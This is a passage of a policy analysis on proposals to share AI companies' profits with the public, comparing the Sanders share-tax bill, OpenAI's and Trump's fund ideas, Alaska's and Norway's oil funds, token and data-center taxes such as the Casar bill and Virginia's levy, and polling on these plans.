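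The oyster precedent is weaker than it looks. In 2015 the Court ruled, in *Horne v. Department of Agriculture*, that the government had to pay raisin growers for the part of their crop it made them set aside, which was 47 percent in one year. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that the oyster case was different because the oysters had belonged to Maryland in the first place. The Sanders bill opens by declaring AI "a public resource" built from humanity's books, songs and code, which may be an attempt to make AI look more like the oysters. But no law makes the public the owner of what AI companies have built, as Maryland's law made the state the owner of its oysters. *Horne* does not settle the question either, because the raisin program was not a tax.

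Opponents could also argue that the bill's tax is a tax on owning property. The Constitution requires Congress to divide such a tax among the states by population, which would be unworkable here. The bill calls the tax an excise on AI activity, and the outcome might depend on whether judges accepted that description.

### OpenAI, Trump and the citizen's dividend

OpenAI proposed a voluntary version two months before Sanders introduced his bill. The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026) describes a nationally managed fund, partly seeded by AI companies, that would pay its returns to citizens. The fund would own a range of long-term assets, including companies that make or use AI. OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory" in *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), and has since awarded grants to 14 independent projects developing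 ideas on the same themes. Tech Policy Press complained that the fund's mechanisms were vague.

The share donations under discussion would pay each person little. Fortune (2026) reported in June that industry sources expected OpenAI to donate between 1 and 5 percent of its shares. In July, Moon (2026) relayed a Financial Times report that Sam Altman was suggesting 5 percent from each leading AI company. Five percent of OpenAI and Anthropic together would be worth about $118 billion at their 2026 valuations. A 5 percent payout on that would be $5.9 billion, or $17 a person. For 5 percent donations to fund Sanders's $1,020 a person, the companies would have to be worth $140 trillion, more than the world economy produces in a year.

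President Trump has talked about something similar. In June he told reporters about concepts in which "the American public essentially becomes a partner with the companies", and said people would like AI better as a result (Fortune, 2026). Later that month he said it would "make 'em rich" (Hale, 2026). The White House had published no details by the end of July, according to the Congressional Research Service.

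Even if companies gave the shares as a gift, Congress would probably have to act. Trump signed an order calling for a fund in February 2025, but American Action Forum, a conservative think tank, argues that lawmakers would at least have to establish it. The administration has already bought into companies without a fund, in 32 deals through four agencies. Fortune (2026) found that only one of those agencies has clear legal authority to own shares and that nobody keeps a single list of the holdings. No rule entitles the public to any of the gains.

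The largest proposal comes from the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that writes detailed scenarios about AI. Its plan includes a citizen's dividend that would reach $1 million a person by 2035, according to Webull's *Could AI Pay Americans $1 Million Each?* For the US population, that would total $342 trillion, nearly three times what the world now produces in a year. Such a dividend makes sense only in the scenario's economy, which grows about 200-fold during the 2030s. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and the plan depends on the US and Chinese governments agreeing to delay superintelligence until 2040.

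| Proposal | Size | Source of the money | Control | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders bill | $7 trillion, or about $1,020 a person each year | Compulsory tax in shares | Seven commissioners vote half the shares | Introduced in June, lapses in January |
| OpenAI's fund | 1 to 5 percent of a company | Donated shares | Not settled | No final terms |
| Trump's stakes | Not stated | "Partnership" with companies | Not settled | No details published |
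| Citizen's dividend | $1 million a person by 2035 | An economy that AI has greatly enlarged | Government limits on AI development | Part of a scenario |

The voluntary plans are easier to pass because they take little from anyone. For the same reason, they would do little to replace lost wages, and few voters would fight to keep a $17 check.

### Alaska kept the fund and cut the check

Alaska is the main American precedent for paying citizens from a public fund. In 1969 oil companies paid the state $900 million for drilling rights at Prudhoe Bay, and the legislature spent the money within a few years. Much more oil money was coming, and to keep the legislature from spending all of it, Alaskans voted by about two to one in November 1976 for a constitutional amendment. It sends at least 25 percent of the state's oil royalties and similar income to the Alaska Permanent Fund and allows the state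 to use the principal only for investments that earn income. Repealing the amendment would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers of the legislature and a majority of voters.

The amendment left the use of the fund's earnings to ordinary law, and an ordinary law created the dividend. In June 1982 the US Supreme Court struck down the first version, which gave more money to people who had lived in Alaska longer. The legislature then paid everyone $1,000 that year. For the next three decades the state set the dividend by formula at roughly half of the fund's average yearly earnings over five years, and most people assumed it was automatic. In a 1999 advisory vote, about 83 percent of voters opposed spending the earnings on government.

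In 2016, after oil prices collapsed, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half the money for the dividend. Each Alaskan got $1,022 instead of about $2,050. State senator Bill Wielechowski and two former legislators sued, and in 2017 the Alaska Supreme Court ruled against them. The formula was still law, but the legislature had to appropriate the money every year, and a governor could veto it.

A 2018 law then limited what the state could take from the fund each year to 5.25 percent of its average value at first, and later to 5 percent. The law did not set how to divide this money between dividends and services such as schools and police, so legislators have fought over the split ever since. Mike Dunleavy won the governorship in 2018 by promising full dividends under the old formula, which would have been about $3,000 in 2019, but the legislature paid $1,606.

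The Sanders bill lists the more recent payments as a point in Alaska's favor. They were $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2025 payment was the same size as the first one in 1982, which would be worth about $3,300 after adjusting for inflation. Meanwhile the fund grew from about $53 billion in 2016 to more than $80 billion. The dividend was too popular for politicians to abolish, but they still cut it when the alternative was a new tax or fewer services.

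The Sanders bill would protect the public less than Alaska does. An ordinary law would create its fund, so a later Congress could spend the principal by passing another law. As in Alaska since 2017, the payout would depend on a yearly vote by legislators. The bill says only that yearly sums "are authorized to be appropriated", which permits Congress to provide the money but doesn't provide it. Without a further vote, the payment would be zero. Congress could also spend the money on health care, education or housing instead of checks, so the dividend would compete with other programs from the first year.

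Part of this problem is easy to fix. The Alaska court based its ruling on a clause in the state constitution that forbids dedicating state revenue to a particular purpose. The US Constitution has no such clause for spending of this kind, so the bill could appropriate the payout permanently, as Congress does for Social Security. Opponents would then have to pass a law to stop the checks.

### What Norway does differently

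Norway began paying its oil revenue into a fund in 1996. The fund now holds about $2 trillion, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian, but it sends no checks. The government spends a small percentage of it each year through the ordinary budget, covering about a quarter of public spending. Since 2017 the guideline has been 3 percent, the fund's expected return after inflation, down from 4 percent.

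No constitutional amendment protects Norway's fund, and parliament could change the guideline with a simple majority. The fund has lasted because parties on both sides support it and the whole budget now relies on it. Its survival is evidence against the view that a fund can last only if voters receive a visible payment. The US would find it hard to copy, since Norway built up the fund with budget surpluses and few other debts, while the US government borrows heavily every year. An American government under pressure would be more tempted to spend the principal.

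The investments also differ. Norway and Alaska received cash for their oil and used it to buy shares and other assets around the world. Norway's fund owns about 1.5 percent of the world's listed shares and may not hold more than 10 percent of the votes in any one company. The Sanders fund would hold half of every large American company in one industry and could not spread its risk without giving up control. OpenAI's version is closer to Norway's because it would hold a wider range of assets.

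### Does owning the shares first solve the commitment problem?

A public fund makes it hard for a company to back out of sharing profits, since the company cannot easily cancel shares that the Treasury already holds. The Sanders bill would also block some other ways of avoiding the tax. A new firm would owe the tax within about 90 days of reaching $200 million in AI receipts, so moving the technology into a startup would gain little. A company that underpaid would owe enough shares to raise the fund's stake to 60 percent. If an American company arranged for a foreign one to buy it but kept its managers and much of its business in the United States, the tax authorities could still treat it as American. The bill would do little about researchers who leave and found a company abroad.

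But keeping the promise would then depend on Congress, which could sell the shares, spend the income elsewhere or let the payments lapse. Alaska's record supports Russell Long's warning, made about the oil tax, that earmarking money does not bind later legislators.

Giving the shares directly to citizens, a policy called universal basic capital, would make the shares harder to take back, because Congress would have to seize them from more than 300 million accounts. But some people would sell quickly or cheaply, and scattered small shareholders rarely control a company. Epoch AI, a research institute, argues that a democratically run fund that used its votes aggressively might give citizens more control over companies than owning the shares themselves would. Either approach would give them more control than cash payments do.

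### Would a state that profits from AI regulate it?

The federal government already takes 21 cents of each dollar of corporate profit in tax. If it also owned half of the company, it would have a claim on half of the remaining 79 cents, for a total of about 60 cents. If a safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10 percent, the Sanders fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payout would fall by about $100 a person. Companies fighting the rule could tell every voter how much the rule would cost them.

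In 1998 the tobacco companies settled lawsuits with US states by promising yearly payments that depend on cigarette sales, which gave the states a financial interest in companies they regulated. Five years later an Illinois judge ordered Philip Morris to post a $12 billion bond before it could appeal against a verdict, and the company warned that it might not be able to make its next payment to the states. More than 30 states asked the court to reduce the bond. Their financial interest led them to protect the company from ruin, but the states kept regulating tobacco, and many raised cigarette taxes and banned smoking in restaurants and bars during the same decade.

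Norway's experience is similar. Its fund excludes companies that break its ethical rules, but in November 2025 parliament suspended such exclusions while the government reviewed the rules. The finance minister, Jens Stoltenberg, had warned that the rules might force the fund to sell its shares in the largest American technology companies.

Sanders sees the shares as a way for the public to control AI and "slow it down". His bill directs the commissioners to promote worker welfare, public safety and fair competition, among other goals, and protects their representatives on company boards from lawsuits when those goals conflict with profit. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* objects that a government with seats on company boards would have perverse incentives. Its incentives would at least be mixed, since the same commissioners would look after public safety and the fund's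 solvency.

The bill also contains a rule that would defeat much of Sanders's purpose. The commissioners may not use their votes in competing companies in any way that coordinates how those companies compete. This is a normal precaution against a state-run cartel, but it would probably prevent the fund from arranging a joint slowdown. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, so a slowdown is likely to work only if the companies do it together. To slow them all, Congress would still have to pass an ordinary safety law that applied to every company.

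A small donated stake would change the government's incentives much less. Owning 5 percent would raise its share of each dollar of profit from 21 cents to about 25. The political effect may matter more. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that AI companies may want a public stake as insurance against regulation, and Trump's remark that people would like AI better if they shared in it is consistent with this. The government would get few votes in the companies and little money for the public, while the companies could describe any strict rule as an attack on the public's own savings.

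## Could a tax on computing or AI tokens pass and last?

A tax would give the public part of the money from AI without making the government a shareholder in companies it regulates. It could also get through the Senate more easily than most AI laws, because Congress can pass tax bills by a simple majority under budget reconciliation. Faivre and Cen (2026) count this as a significant advantage in *Taxing Artificial Intelligence*. But a later Congress could repeal the tax by the same simple majority. While the tax lasted, companies could raise their prices, move their computers or lose customers to untaxed AI.

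### What could a government tax?

Ramzanali (2026), in *34 Ways to Tax AI*, sorts the options by who would pay, from data center operators to wealthy heirs, and does not recommend any single one. Most of the taxes aimed at AI itself fall on one of five things:

| Tax on | Who pays first | Who probably bears the cost | Easiest way to avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Importers and data center owners | AI companies, then their customers | Install the chips abroad |
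| Data center electricity or receipts | Data center operators | Cloud customers, including AI companies | Build in another state or country |
| Tokens sold | AI companies | Mostly customers, many of them businesses | Customers run open models themselves |
| AI revenue | AI companies | The same customers | Fold AI into the price of other products |
| Excess profits | AI companies | Shareholders | Record the profits in a low-tax country |

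Whether the buyer or the seller bears the tax depends on which has better alternatives. The seller can add the tax to a hospital's bill if the hospital has no good substitute for the AI service, but has to absorb it if the hospital could switch to a free model. At Anthropic's operating margin of 11 percent, a 3 percent tax on revenue would take about 27 percent of operating profit if the company couldn't raise its prices.

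Economists generally prefer to tax excess profits. Korinek and Lockwood (2026) explain in *The future of tax policy* that a government can tax returns above what an investor needed without discouraging the investment. However, OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI pay no federal corporate income tax because they are not profitable, according to Ramzanali. Gordon and Patel write in *AI Tax Debate Misses The Threat That's Already Here* that windfalls are hard to capture under current tax rules and that any real revenue may be years away. A tax on tokens or revenue would bring in money even while the companies report losses.

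The tax would also need a clear definition of what it covers. Economist Douglas Holtz-Eakin doubted that this was possible, saying in Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* that "it's hard to figure out what one token is". The same sentence can contain different numbers of tokens depending on the model and the language. Data centers are easier to find, but a white paper by Democratic staff of the Senate Finance Committee (2026) proposes exempting internet infrastructure, small corporate IT departments and small local operators that don't serve the giant cloud companies. These exemptions are reasonable, but companies could try to qualify for them to avoid the tax.

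### A token tax in numbers

*Position*, an Oxford paper by Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), describes a token tax as a percentage added to the price when an AI company sells the use of a model. At a 10 percent rate, the government would collect 10 cents on $1 of tokens.

Suppose that a company sells 100 trillion tokens a year at $10 per million, for total sales of $1 billion. A 2 percent tax raises $20 million. A fixed tax of 20 cents per million tokens raises the same amount at first, but the two soon diverge:

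| | Price per million tokens | Tokens sold | Revenue from 2 percent tax | Revenue from fixed tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | $10 | 100 trillion | $20 million | $20 million |
| Price falls by 90 percent | $1 | 100 trillion | $2 million | $20 million |
| Use then grows fivefold | $1 | 500 trillion | $10 million | $100 million |
| 40 percent of that use moves to open models | $1 | 300 trillion | $6 million | $60 million |

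The fixed tax keeps more of its revenue as prices fall, but at the lower price it amounts to 20 percent of the bill. That would push more customers toward open models, which they can download and run on their own machines. A percentage tax gives customers less reason to leave but loses revenue if prices fall faster than use grows.

Irwin and colleagues prefer a token tax to a compute tax partly because they think its revenue would be steadier. If a company learns to produce the same 1,000 tokens with half the computing, a compute tax collects half as much, while a fixed tax per token collects the same amount. But the tax they propose is a percentage of the price, so its revenue would also fall if the company passed its savings on to customers.

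Companies could also undercount their tokens. Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers check the counts against their own logs. If that failed, the tax office would charge a standard amount for each type of model, as Norway does with oil, and as a last resort it would inspect the model's inner workings. They concede that the first two methods are unsolved problems, so enforcement today would depend on inspections, which companies would resist to protect their trade secrets. A tax on the amounts customers pay avoids most of these problems because ordinary accounts already record those amounts.

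Open models are harder to tax, since a company that runs one on its own computers buys nothing that a tax office could see. Irwin and colleagues suggest an international registry of advanced chips and monitoring built into the hardware. That would mean building a large surveillance system to collect a tax of a few percent.

### The Casar bill

Representative Greg Casar of Texas, who chairs the Congressional Progressive Caucus, introduced a token tax bill, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on 6 August 2026. It went to two House committees, including Ways and Means, which approved Nixon's plan when Wilbur Mills chaired it.

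PolicyRisk's *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary of the bill, explains that a large AI company would pay whichever of these is higher:

- 2 percent of the market value of the tokens its models process
- 3 percent of what it charges for AI services, including some deals with its own affiliates

These rates apply while unemployment is at or below 5 percent, on a measure that also counts people who have given up looking for work. Above that level, the rates rise with unemployment.

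Despite its name, the token tax would mostly work as a 3 percent tax on sales. A company that sells all its tokens at market value would always owe more under that calculation than under the 2 percent tax on token value. The 2 percent tax matters only when the tokens are worth more than one and a half times the company's sales. For example, a company with $1 billion in sales that also processed $1 billion worth of tokens for free users would owe 2 percent of $2 billion, or $40 million, instead of $30 million. Casar says he taxes the higher amount so that companies can't escape by redefining a token.

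For open models, the company using the model would pay the tax, but only if it used the model to cut its labor costs. *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (Office of Rep. Greg Casar, 2026) presents this as part of taxing big AI companies. The rule would be hard to enforce, because the tax office would have to establish why a company employs fewer people than before.

All the revenue would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would make grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, health, housing and infrastructure. The jobs would have to offer at least 30 hours a week, health coverage like that of federal employees and 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. Up to 20 percent of the fund could pay for training.

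At the starting rate of 3 percent, the program would be small. At its third-quarter pace, Anthropic takes in about $67 billion a year, so it would owe about $2 billion in tax. If each job cost $60,000 a year in pay and benefits, that would fund about 34,000 jobs. At the same cost per job, the 1.4 million public jobs in Jimmy Carter's plan would cost $84 billion a year, and a 3 percent tax would need $2.8 trillion in AI sales to raise that much. The program depends on the bill's rising tax rate to become large enough for mass unemployment.

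Casar opposes sending everyone money instead. TaxProf Blog's *NY Times* excerpt from an August interview quotes him as finding "a small universal basic income for everyone dystopic" because Americans want to contribute. Senator Russell Long's reasoning was much the same, but his jobs would have replaced ordinary welfare for many parents, while Casar's would come on top of existing benefits. Unlike Long's plan, Casar's bill doesn't guarantee a job, because the organizations that win grants would choose whom to hire.

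The emphasis on work should help the bill politically. Congress rejected Nixon's income floor but kept Long's bonus for low-paid workers, and voters who resent payments to people who don't work may accept wages for child care workers. But Congress never enacted Long's guaranteed jobs or Carter's public ones. Jobs also cost more per person. The $60,000 for one job would pay about 59 people the $1,020 a year that Senator Sanders advertises. The jobs program would therefore have far fewer beneficiaries, though each would have much more reason to defend it.

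### Would it slow useful work?

Korinek and Lockwood support a token tax on consumers but want to exempt businesses. They compare a tax on computing to taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Casar (2026), in *Tax AI to Create Jobs*, called for nearly the opposite, with a higher rate on AI used by big corporations than on AI used by individuals, and his bill taxes sales to both.

The case for exempting businesses is that taxing something they use in production changes how they produce. Suppose a task costs $98 with AI and $100 with a worker. A 3 percent tax raises the cost of AI to $100.94, so the company uses the worker. The task now takes $2 more in resources, and the government collects nothing. The same AI can also be taxed more than once. If a developer sells $100 of AI to a software firm that resells it for $200, and the tax applies to both sales, the government collects $3 on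 the first and $6 on the second, for a total of 4.5 percent of the final price.

Existing taxes already push employers toward AI, though. OnLabor, a blog about labor law, notes that employers pay payroll tax on workers but can write off the cost of AI. The write-off is a weak argument because employers can deduct wages too, but the payroll tax does favor AI. A worker paid $100 costs the employer $107.65, so an employer would choose AI that costs $105, even though the worker costs less before tax. A 3 percent tax on the AI would raise its cost to $108.15 and make the worker cheaper again. The same tax would also fall on AI that replaces nobody, such as a model that helps chemists find drugs.

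When AI is much cheaper than a worker, the tax makes almost no difference. Suppose a company replaces someone earning $60,000 with $6,000 worth of AI. A 3 percent tax collects $180, while the government loses $9,180 in payroll taxes from the worker and employer combined. Casar says his tax would grow as unemployment grows, and it would, but falling AI prices could put more jobs at risk while reducing the tax collected for each job lost.

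Most of the money in this example goes to the employer, which saves at least $54,000. If it keeps the saving as profit, the ordinary 21 percent corporate tax would take over $11,000. Gordon and Patel make a similar case for taxing income from capital better instead of creating a special tax on AI. That would require closing existing loopholes first. Ramzanali cites an effective federal rate of 3.6 percent for Meta, and at that rate the tax on the same saving would be less than $2,000.

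Gordon and Patel also argue that slowing AI conflicts with raising money, because a tax that sharply cuts AI use also cuts its own revenue. This matters to them because their main concern is federal debt, which the Congressional Budget Office expects to rise from 101 percent of GDP to 175 percent by 2056. It matters less for Casar, who calls slower adoption "a feature as much as a bug", because if his tax saves a job, the government doesn't need to pay for a new one.

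Critics of taxing computing mostly disagree with the goal of slowing AI. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, considers a compute tax about as bad as a tax can be by the usual economic standards, but accepts that it could be sensible for someone who simply wants less AI. Nobel laureate Simon Johnson wants to slow automation, and the Cato Institute (2026) quotes him calling a compute tax "a sensible policy lever to consider" for that reason.

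Irwin and colleagues rate the risk to innovation as low for a token tax and high for a compute tax. Their low rating assumes that businesses pay no tax on AI they use to produce other things, so it does not apply to Casar's version. Researchers have not measured the effect on innovation. INET Oxford's announcement of an October seminar by Irwin, *Token taxes as a mechanism for reducing AI-driven power concentration*, says that many technical, economic and legal questions remain unanswered.

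Taxes on data centers raise the same concerns, but critics' own figures suggest that a modest tax would do limited harm. Senator Mark Warner wants to stop data center owners from deducting the full cost of equipment in the year they buy it. Lautz, DiSalvo and Watson estimate in *New Congressional Data Center Tax Proposals Threaten US AI Investment* that the change would raise $29.9 billion over ten years and reduce long-run growth by less than 0.05 percent.

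A tax on data center revenue could do more damage to less profitable businesses. The Cato Institute (2026) applied a 3 percent federal tax, the kind that Senator Ron Wyden has proposed, to a model data center with $220 million in revenue and a 15 percent profit margin. The tax would be $6.6 million, a fifth of the center's $33 million profit. With a 5 percent margin, it would be three-fifths of the profit. Existing taxes take between 24 and 80 percent of the model center's profit, depending on its location.

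### Virginia's tax on data centers

Virginia, the world's largest hub for data centers, has enacted a tax on their electricity that is widely described as the first in the US. Governor Abigail Spanberger signed it on 30 June 2026, according to Williams Mullen's *Virginia Budget Creates New Electricity Consumption Tax for Data Centers* (2026). Operators pay 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour, including for power they generate themselves. A data center drawing 100 megawatts all year would owe about $9.6 million.

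Virginia will refund anything it collects above $600 million a year from its tax on data center electricity use. Data centers would reach that cap at about 55 billion kilowatt-hours. Further growth would then add no revenue and would lower the effective rate for everyone. The tax expires on 1 July 2028, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Virginia Legislature Approves Tax on Data Center Electricity Consumption*.

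Virginia's Senate voted to end data centers' sales tax exemption early, and later floated a fee on backup generators that would have raised $582 million in the first year and $1.2 billion in the second, according to Bloomberg Law's *Virginia Senate Floats Data Center Fee to End Budget Impasse*. The final deal raises at most $1.2 billion over both years and keeps the exemption until 2035. TaxProf Blog's *Virginia Rewrites the Tax Bargain for AI Data Centers* (2026) calls the result "essentially what industry lobbyists asked for" and estimates that the exemption is worth roughly three times the most the tax can raise.

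Kiplinger's *Virginia Approves First-of-Its-Kind Data Center Power Consumption Tax* reports that Spanberger and some delegates opposed ending the exemption early partly because they feared for the state's reputation as a stable place to invest. Virginia kept its promise to the companies because it wanted their future business, while its residents, who can't move elsewhere as easily, got a tax that lasts two years.

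The companies' bargaining power may be shrinking. E&E News' *Virginia Dems clinch deal to tax data centers* explains that the industry used to defend its tax breaks by threatening to move, but that other states are now considering restrictions or bans. A federal tax would remove the advantage of moving to another state. Tax Foundation's *Should We Tax Artificial Intelligence?* describes a more direct proposal from Republican Senator Bernie Moreno, a 100 percent federal tax on state and local incentives for large AI data centers. That tax would make Virginia's exemption worthless to those companies.

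### Could a federal tax pass, and would it last?

Like the Sanders bill, Casar's will lapse in January 2027 and could face a veto if he reintroduces it. Reconciliation would get the tax past a Senate filibuster, but it excludes provisions that affect the budget only incidentally. The tax and the grants would probably qualify, but the rules on health coverage and paid leave might not.

A smaller tax on data centers has better prospects. Representative Andrea Salinas of Oregon has proposed a tax of 1 cent per kilowatt-hour, which she expects to raise $1.76 billion a year, according to Leddy's *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. The proposed rate is slightly lower than Virginia's, and utilities already measure the electricity.

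Some lawmakers would rather act only after unemployment rises. Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii planned a tax on AI revenue and a separate bill that would start a government response once unemployment had stayed above 5.5 percent for two quarters, according to *AI Tax Coming?* (Kumaresan 2026). Such a trigger is easier to pass because companies that expect no mass unemployment also expect to pay nothing. It also avoids taxing a useful technology based on a forecast that may be wrong.

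The commitment problem gets worse if the tax itself starts only after the trigger is met. Until then nobody receives any money, so nobody would lose anything if Congress repealed the law. By the time unemployment rose, the AI companies would probably be much richer, and they would be lobbying against a tax that had never funded any jobs. Irwin and colleagues' proposal has this problem. They want governments to pass a token tax early, before AI makes governments less dependent on their citizens, but they also suggest phasing it in only once AI profits become transformative.

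Casar's design handles this better because the tax starts low and then rises automatically. Grant recipients and workers would already have something to defend, and companies would have to win a vote to stop each increase instead of just blocking a vote to pass it. The bill's one weak point here is that the Treasury could suspend the tax in an extraordinary national emergency, and companies would surely argue that mass unemployment was one.

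Unemployment is also a crude trigger for an AI tax, because it rises in any recession, whether or not AI is responsible. The tax could go up for the wrong reason, as it would have during the automation scare of the early 1960s. Such a trigger might be acceptable for a jobs program, since people without work need jobs whatever the cause.

Earmarking would protect the money only a little, as the recipients of revenue sharing discovered. In May, Casar pointed to a stronger model, the Universal Service Fund, which subsidizes telephone service for poor households. Regulators adjust its fee every quarter to cover the program's costs, so when the taxed revenue falls, the rate rises and the program doesn't shrink. Casar's bill ties the rate to unemployment, which would not make up for falling token prices.

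A tax with only a few large payers is easier to collect, but each payer has a strong reason to fight it. Casar says AI companies are already putting hundreds of millions of dollars into elections. Still, the oil companies had just as much reason to fight the windfall profit tax, which lasted until it brought in almost no revenue. A token tax could also lose its revenue and end if prices collapsed or customers moved to open models.

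How many companies pay the tax probably matters less than whether they can leave. Oil companies could not move their wells, but AI companies can build new data centers abroad. A tax on sales to American customers would still reach them, an advantage over taxes on chips or electricity. Smaller countries would find such a tax harder to enforce. When European governments taxed American digital companies in a similar way, the United States threatened tariffs.

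## Is the coalition for sharing AI profits stronger than the one of 1970?

Sharing AI profits is about as popular now as Nixon's income plan was when he announced it, and it would benefit many more people. But supporters of Nixon's plan had a single bill, a president who had sent it to Congress and a committee chairman who could steer it through the House. In December 2026, supporters of sharing AI profits have dozens of plans and disagree about whether the public should get cash, jobs, shares or control.

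### Who wants what

Progressives have made the boldest proposals. Senator Bernie Sanders wants the public to own half of each large AI company, largely for the voting power. He told reporters that the public needs "the ability to stand up and say no" to harmful AI and that Sam Altman's ideas do not go that far, according to Roll Call. Representative Greg Casar would tax AI to pay for jobs. Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for new taxes on AI companies and data centers, the Miami Herald reports.

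Other Democrats have milder plans. Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona proposed an "AI Horizon Fund", which would tax large AI companies to pay for union apprenticeships, help for displaced workers, and energy and water systems. Reason Foundation's *Democrats pivot on AI*, which takes a free-market position, treats the plan as a sign that the party is moving from regulation toward redistribution. NOTUS's *Democrats’ Split on AI Grows as a New Plan Emerges* describes Senator Ron Wyden's tax on data centers as an alternative to the moratorium on building them that some progressives want. The two policies conflict, since a tax on data centers raises more money when companies build more of them.

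Some people who share Sanders's goals reject his method. *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* (2026), an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, argues that a government holding half of Nvidia would promote chip sales as eagerly as any private investor. Legal scholars at the LPE Project like the stake partly because the government could regularly sell shares to raise money, but the public would then eventually lose the control that Sanders wants it to have.

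Basic-income advocates want cash for everyone, and many also want ownership. Michael Tubbs, a former mayor of Stockton, California, who ran a cash pilot there, told The New Republic (*The Left-Wing Policy That AI Evangelists Suddenly Love*) that people whom AI harms "have to have an ownership stake". *The AI Pledge for Humanity* calls for a universal dividend and argues that the case for a basic income does not depend on AI. The economist Nancy Folbre, interviewed in *Backing for UBI Is Growing* (Polychroniou, 2026), would add a basic income to existing programs.

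Conservatives who might accept a basic income want it to replace those programs. In *Why Universal Basic Income Is Still a Bad Idea*, Richards (2026), a vice president of the Heritage Foundation, considers Charles Murray's version perhaps the best because its yearly grant of $13,000 would replace Social Security, Medicare, Medicaid and welfare. He still opposes it because he expects Washington to add the grant to existing programs instead. Milton Friedman turned against Nixon's plan in 1970 for almost the same reason.

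Richards also argues that forecasts of permanent unemployment have always been wrong, and cites the committee that warned Lyndon Johnson about computers in 1964. This is a good argument against a basic income justified by mass unemployment, but a weaker one against a dividend, since AI companies could make enormous profits while most people kept their jobs.

The American Enterprise Institute (AEI) is also hostile. Its fellow Matt Weidinger argues that the public still opposes welfare without conditions, whatever technology executives think (*Americans believe in work. The AI crowd hasn't gotten the memo*, 2026).

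Paul Ryan, the former Republican Speaker of the House, is promoting an alternative that would tie aid to work. His American Idea Foundation published a plan for "RISE" pilots in August. Santens (2026), in *Conservatives Demonized UBI as Programmable Currency. Then They Proposed Exactly That*, objects that the pilots would control what recipients buy and monitor them weekly. Santens campaigns for a basic income, so his description is hostile. He also notes that Ryan advises RAISE US, a group that Gina Raimondo, Joe Biden's commerce secretary, launched to counter basic income. Her role suggests that the preference for work over cash crosses party lines, as it did when Russell Long, a Democrat, led the opposition to Nixon's plan.

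President Trump is the most important supporter of a public share among populist Republicans. In June he spoke of "giving back something to the public" (Fortune, 2026). Axios called the Sanders bill a "supercharged version" of what Trump's officials were already discussing. Few Republicans in Congress have followed him. A tax expert at the accounting firm PwC described them as largely quiet about new AI taxes (Leddy, in *Republicans hesitant on AI taxes, says expert*). Senator Bernie Moreno's tax on local incentives for data centers is an exception, but it would limit the companies' subsidies without sharing their profits.

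Unions would gain from Kelly's apprenticeships and perhaps from Casar's jobs, but one of their most prominent tax campaigns of 2026 was not about AI. A California health workers' union sought a tax on billionaires to offset federal cuts to health funding, according to the Tax Policy Center's *AI Wealth, Family Credits, And Billionaire Taxes*.

### What people say about particular plans

Many surveys measure worry about AI, but someone can worry a great deal and still oppose a public fund, so only questions about specific plans are useful here. Two of the surveys below come from the polling firm Verasight: *June 2026 AI Survey* (2026) and *Americans want policymakers to focus on AI* (2026). The others come from Data for Progress, a progressive polling group, and from Just Capital's *65% of Americans Believe They Should Financially Benefit From AI Wealth*.

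| Pollster | Sample and date | Idea | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verasight | 849 adults, 18–19 June 2026 | Require AI companies to transfer half their stock to a public fund | 69% |
| Verasight | 841 adults, same dates | The same, described as Sanders's proposal | 64% |
| Verasight | 1,000 adults, 3–8 June 2026 | Tax AI companies and data centers to pay everyone a dividend | 40% |
| Data for Progress | Voters, July 2026 | Tax AI companies to fund job training | 74% |
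| Data for Progress | Same survey | Tax AI companies to fund a basic income | 59% |
| Just Capital | No sample size or date given | Everyone should benefit financially from AI companies' wealth | 65% |

The 69 percent support for the stock plan and the 40 percent for a dividend are not comparable. In the stock survey, respondents had to either support or oppose the plan, and only 21 percent supported it strongly. In the dividend survey, respondents could tick any of seven ideas. The dividend came first, but free retraining, easier unemployment benefits and an end to tax breaks for data centers were all within four points of it. Only 9 percent wanted policymakers to do nothing.

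Republican support for the stock transfer fell from 59 percent to 48 percent when the question named Sanders, according to Verasight's *What do Americans from both parties agree on?* (2026). Support among all respondents fell five points, which could be due to chance because each version of the question went to only about 850 people.

The Next Web's *Most Americans now say the public should own half* warns that asking whether companies should be "forced" to give up stock affects the answers, but Verasight's question used the milder word "require". A bigger problem is that the question mentioned no cost. People with retirement savings in an index fund might answer differently if they knew the transfer would also take shares from them.

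The Center for Shared AI Prosperity (CSAIP), which aims its work mainly at liberal policymakers, tried to correct for this by having respondents read a short argument for and against each policy before choosing. Its survey covered 56,000 people and 79 policies. CSAIP's *What 56,000 Americans told us about AI policy* (2026) reports that 61 of the 79 policies still had more supporters than opponents. Jobs and training policies did significantly better than taxes, income support or public ownership.

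Other surveys have found the same preference for work. Blue Rose Research, a Democratic polling firm, asked 12,000 Americans to imagine a world where machines do almost all paid work. Respondents wanted the profits shared but generally preferred a government job guarantee to a basic income, according to Ramamurti's *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work*. Consistent Democratic voters leaned toward a basic income, while Trump voters, swing voters and nonvoters preferred the guarantee.

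Yet a direct payment from a tax on AI profits was the first choice in almost every group that Just Capital surveyed. The exception was the youngest adults, who preferred ownership stakes and similar measures. People may see a dividend as their share of something they helped to create and a basic income as welfare, which would fit Steensland's argument that Americans judge aid by whether the recipients deserve it. The surveys differ too much in format to prove this, but supporters of cash payments would probably do better to call them dividends.

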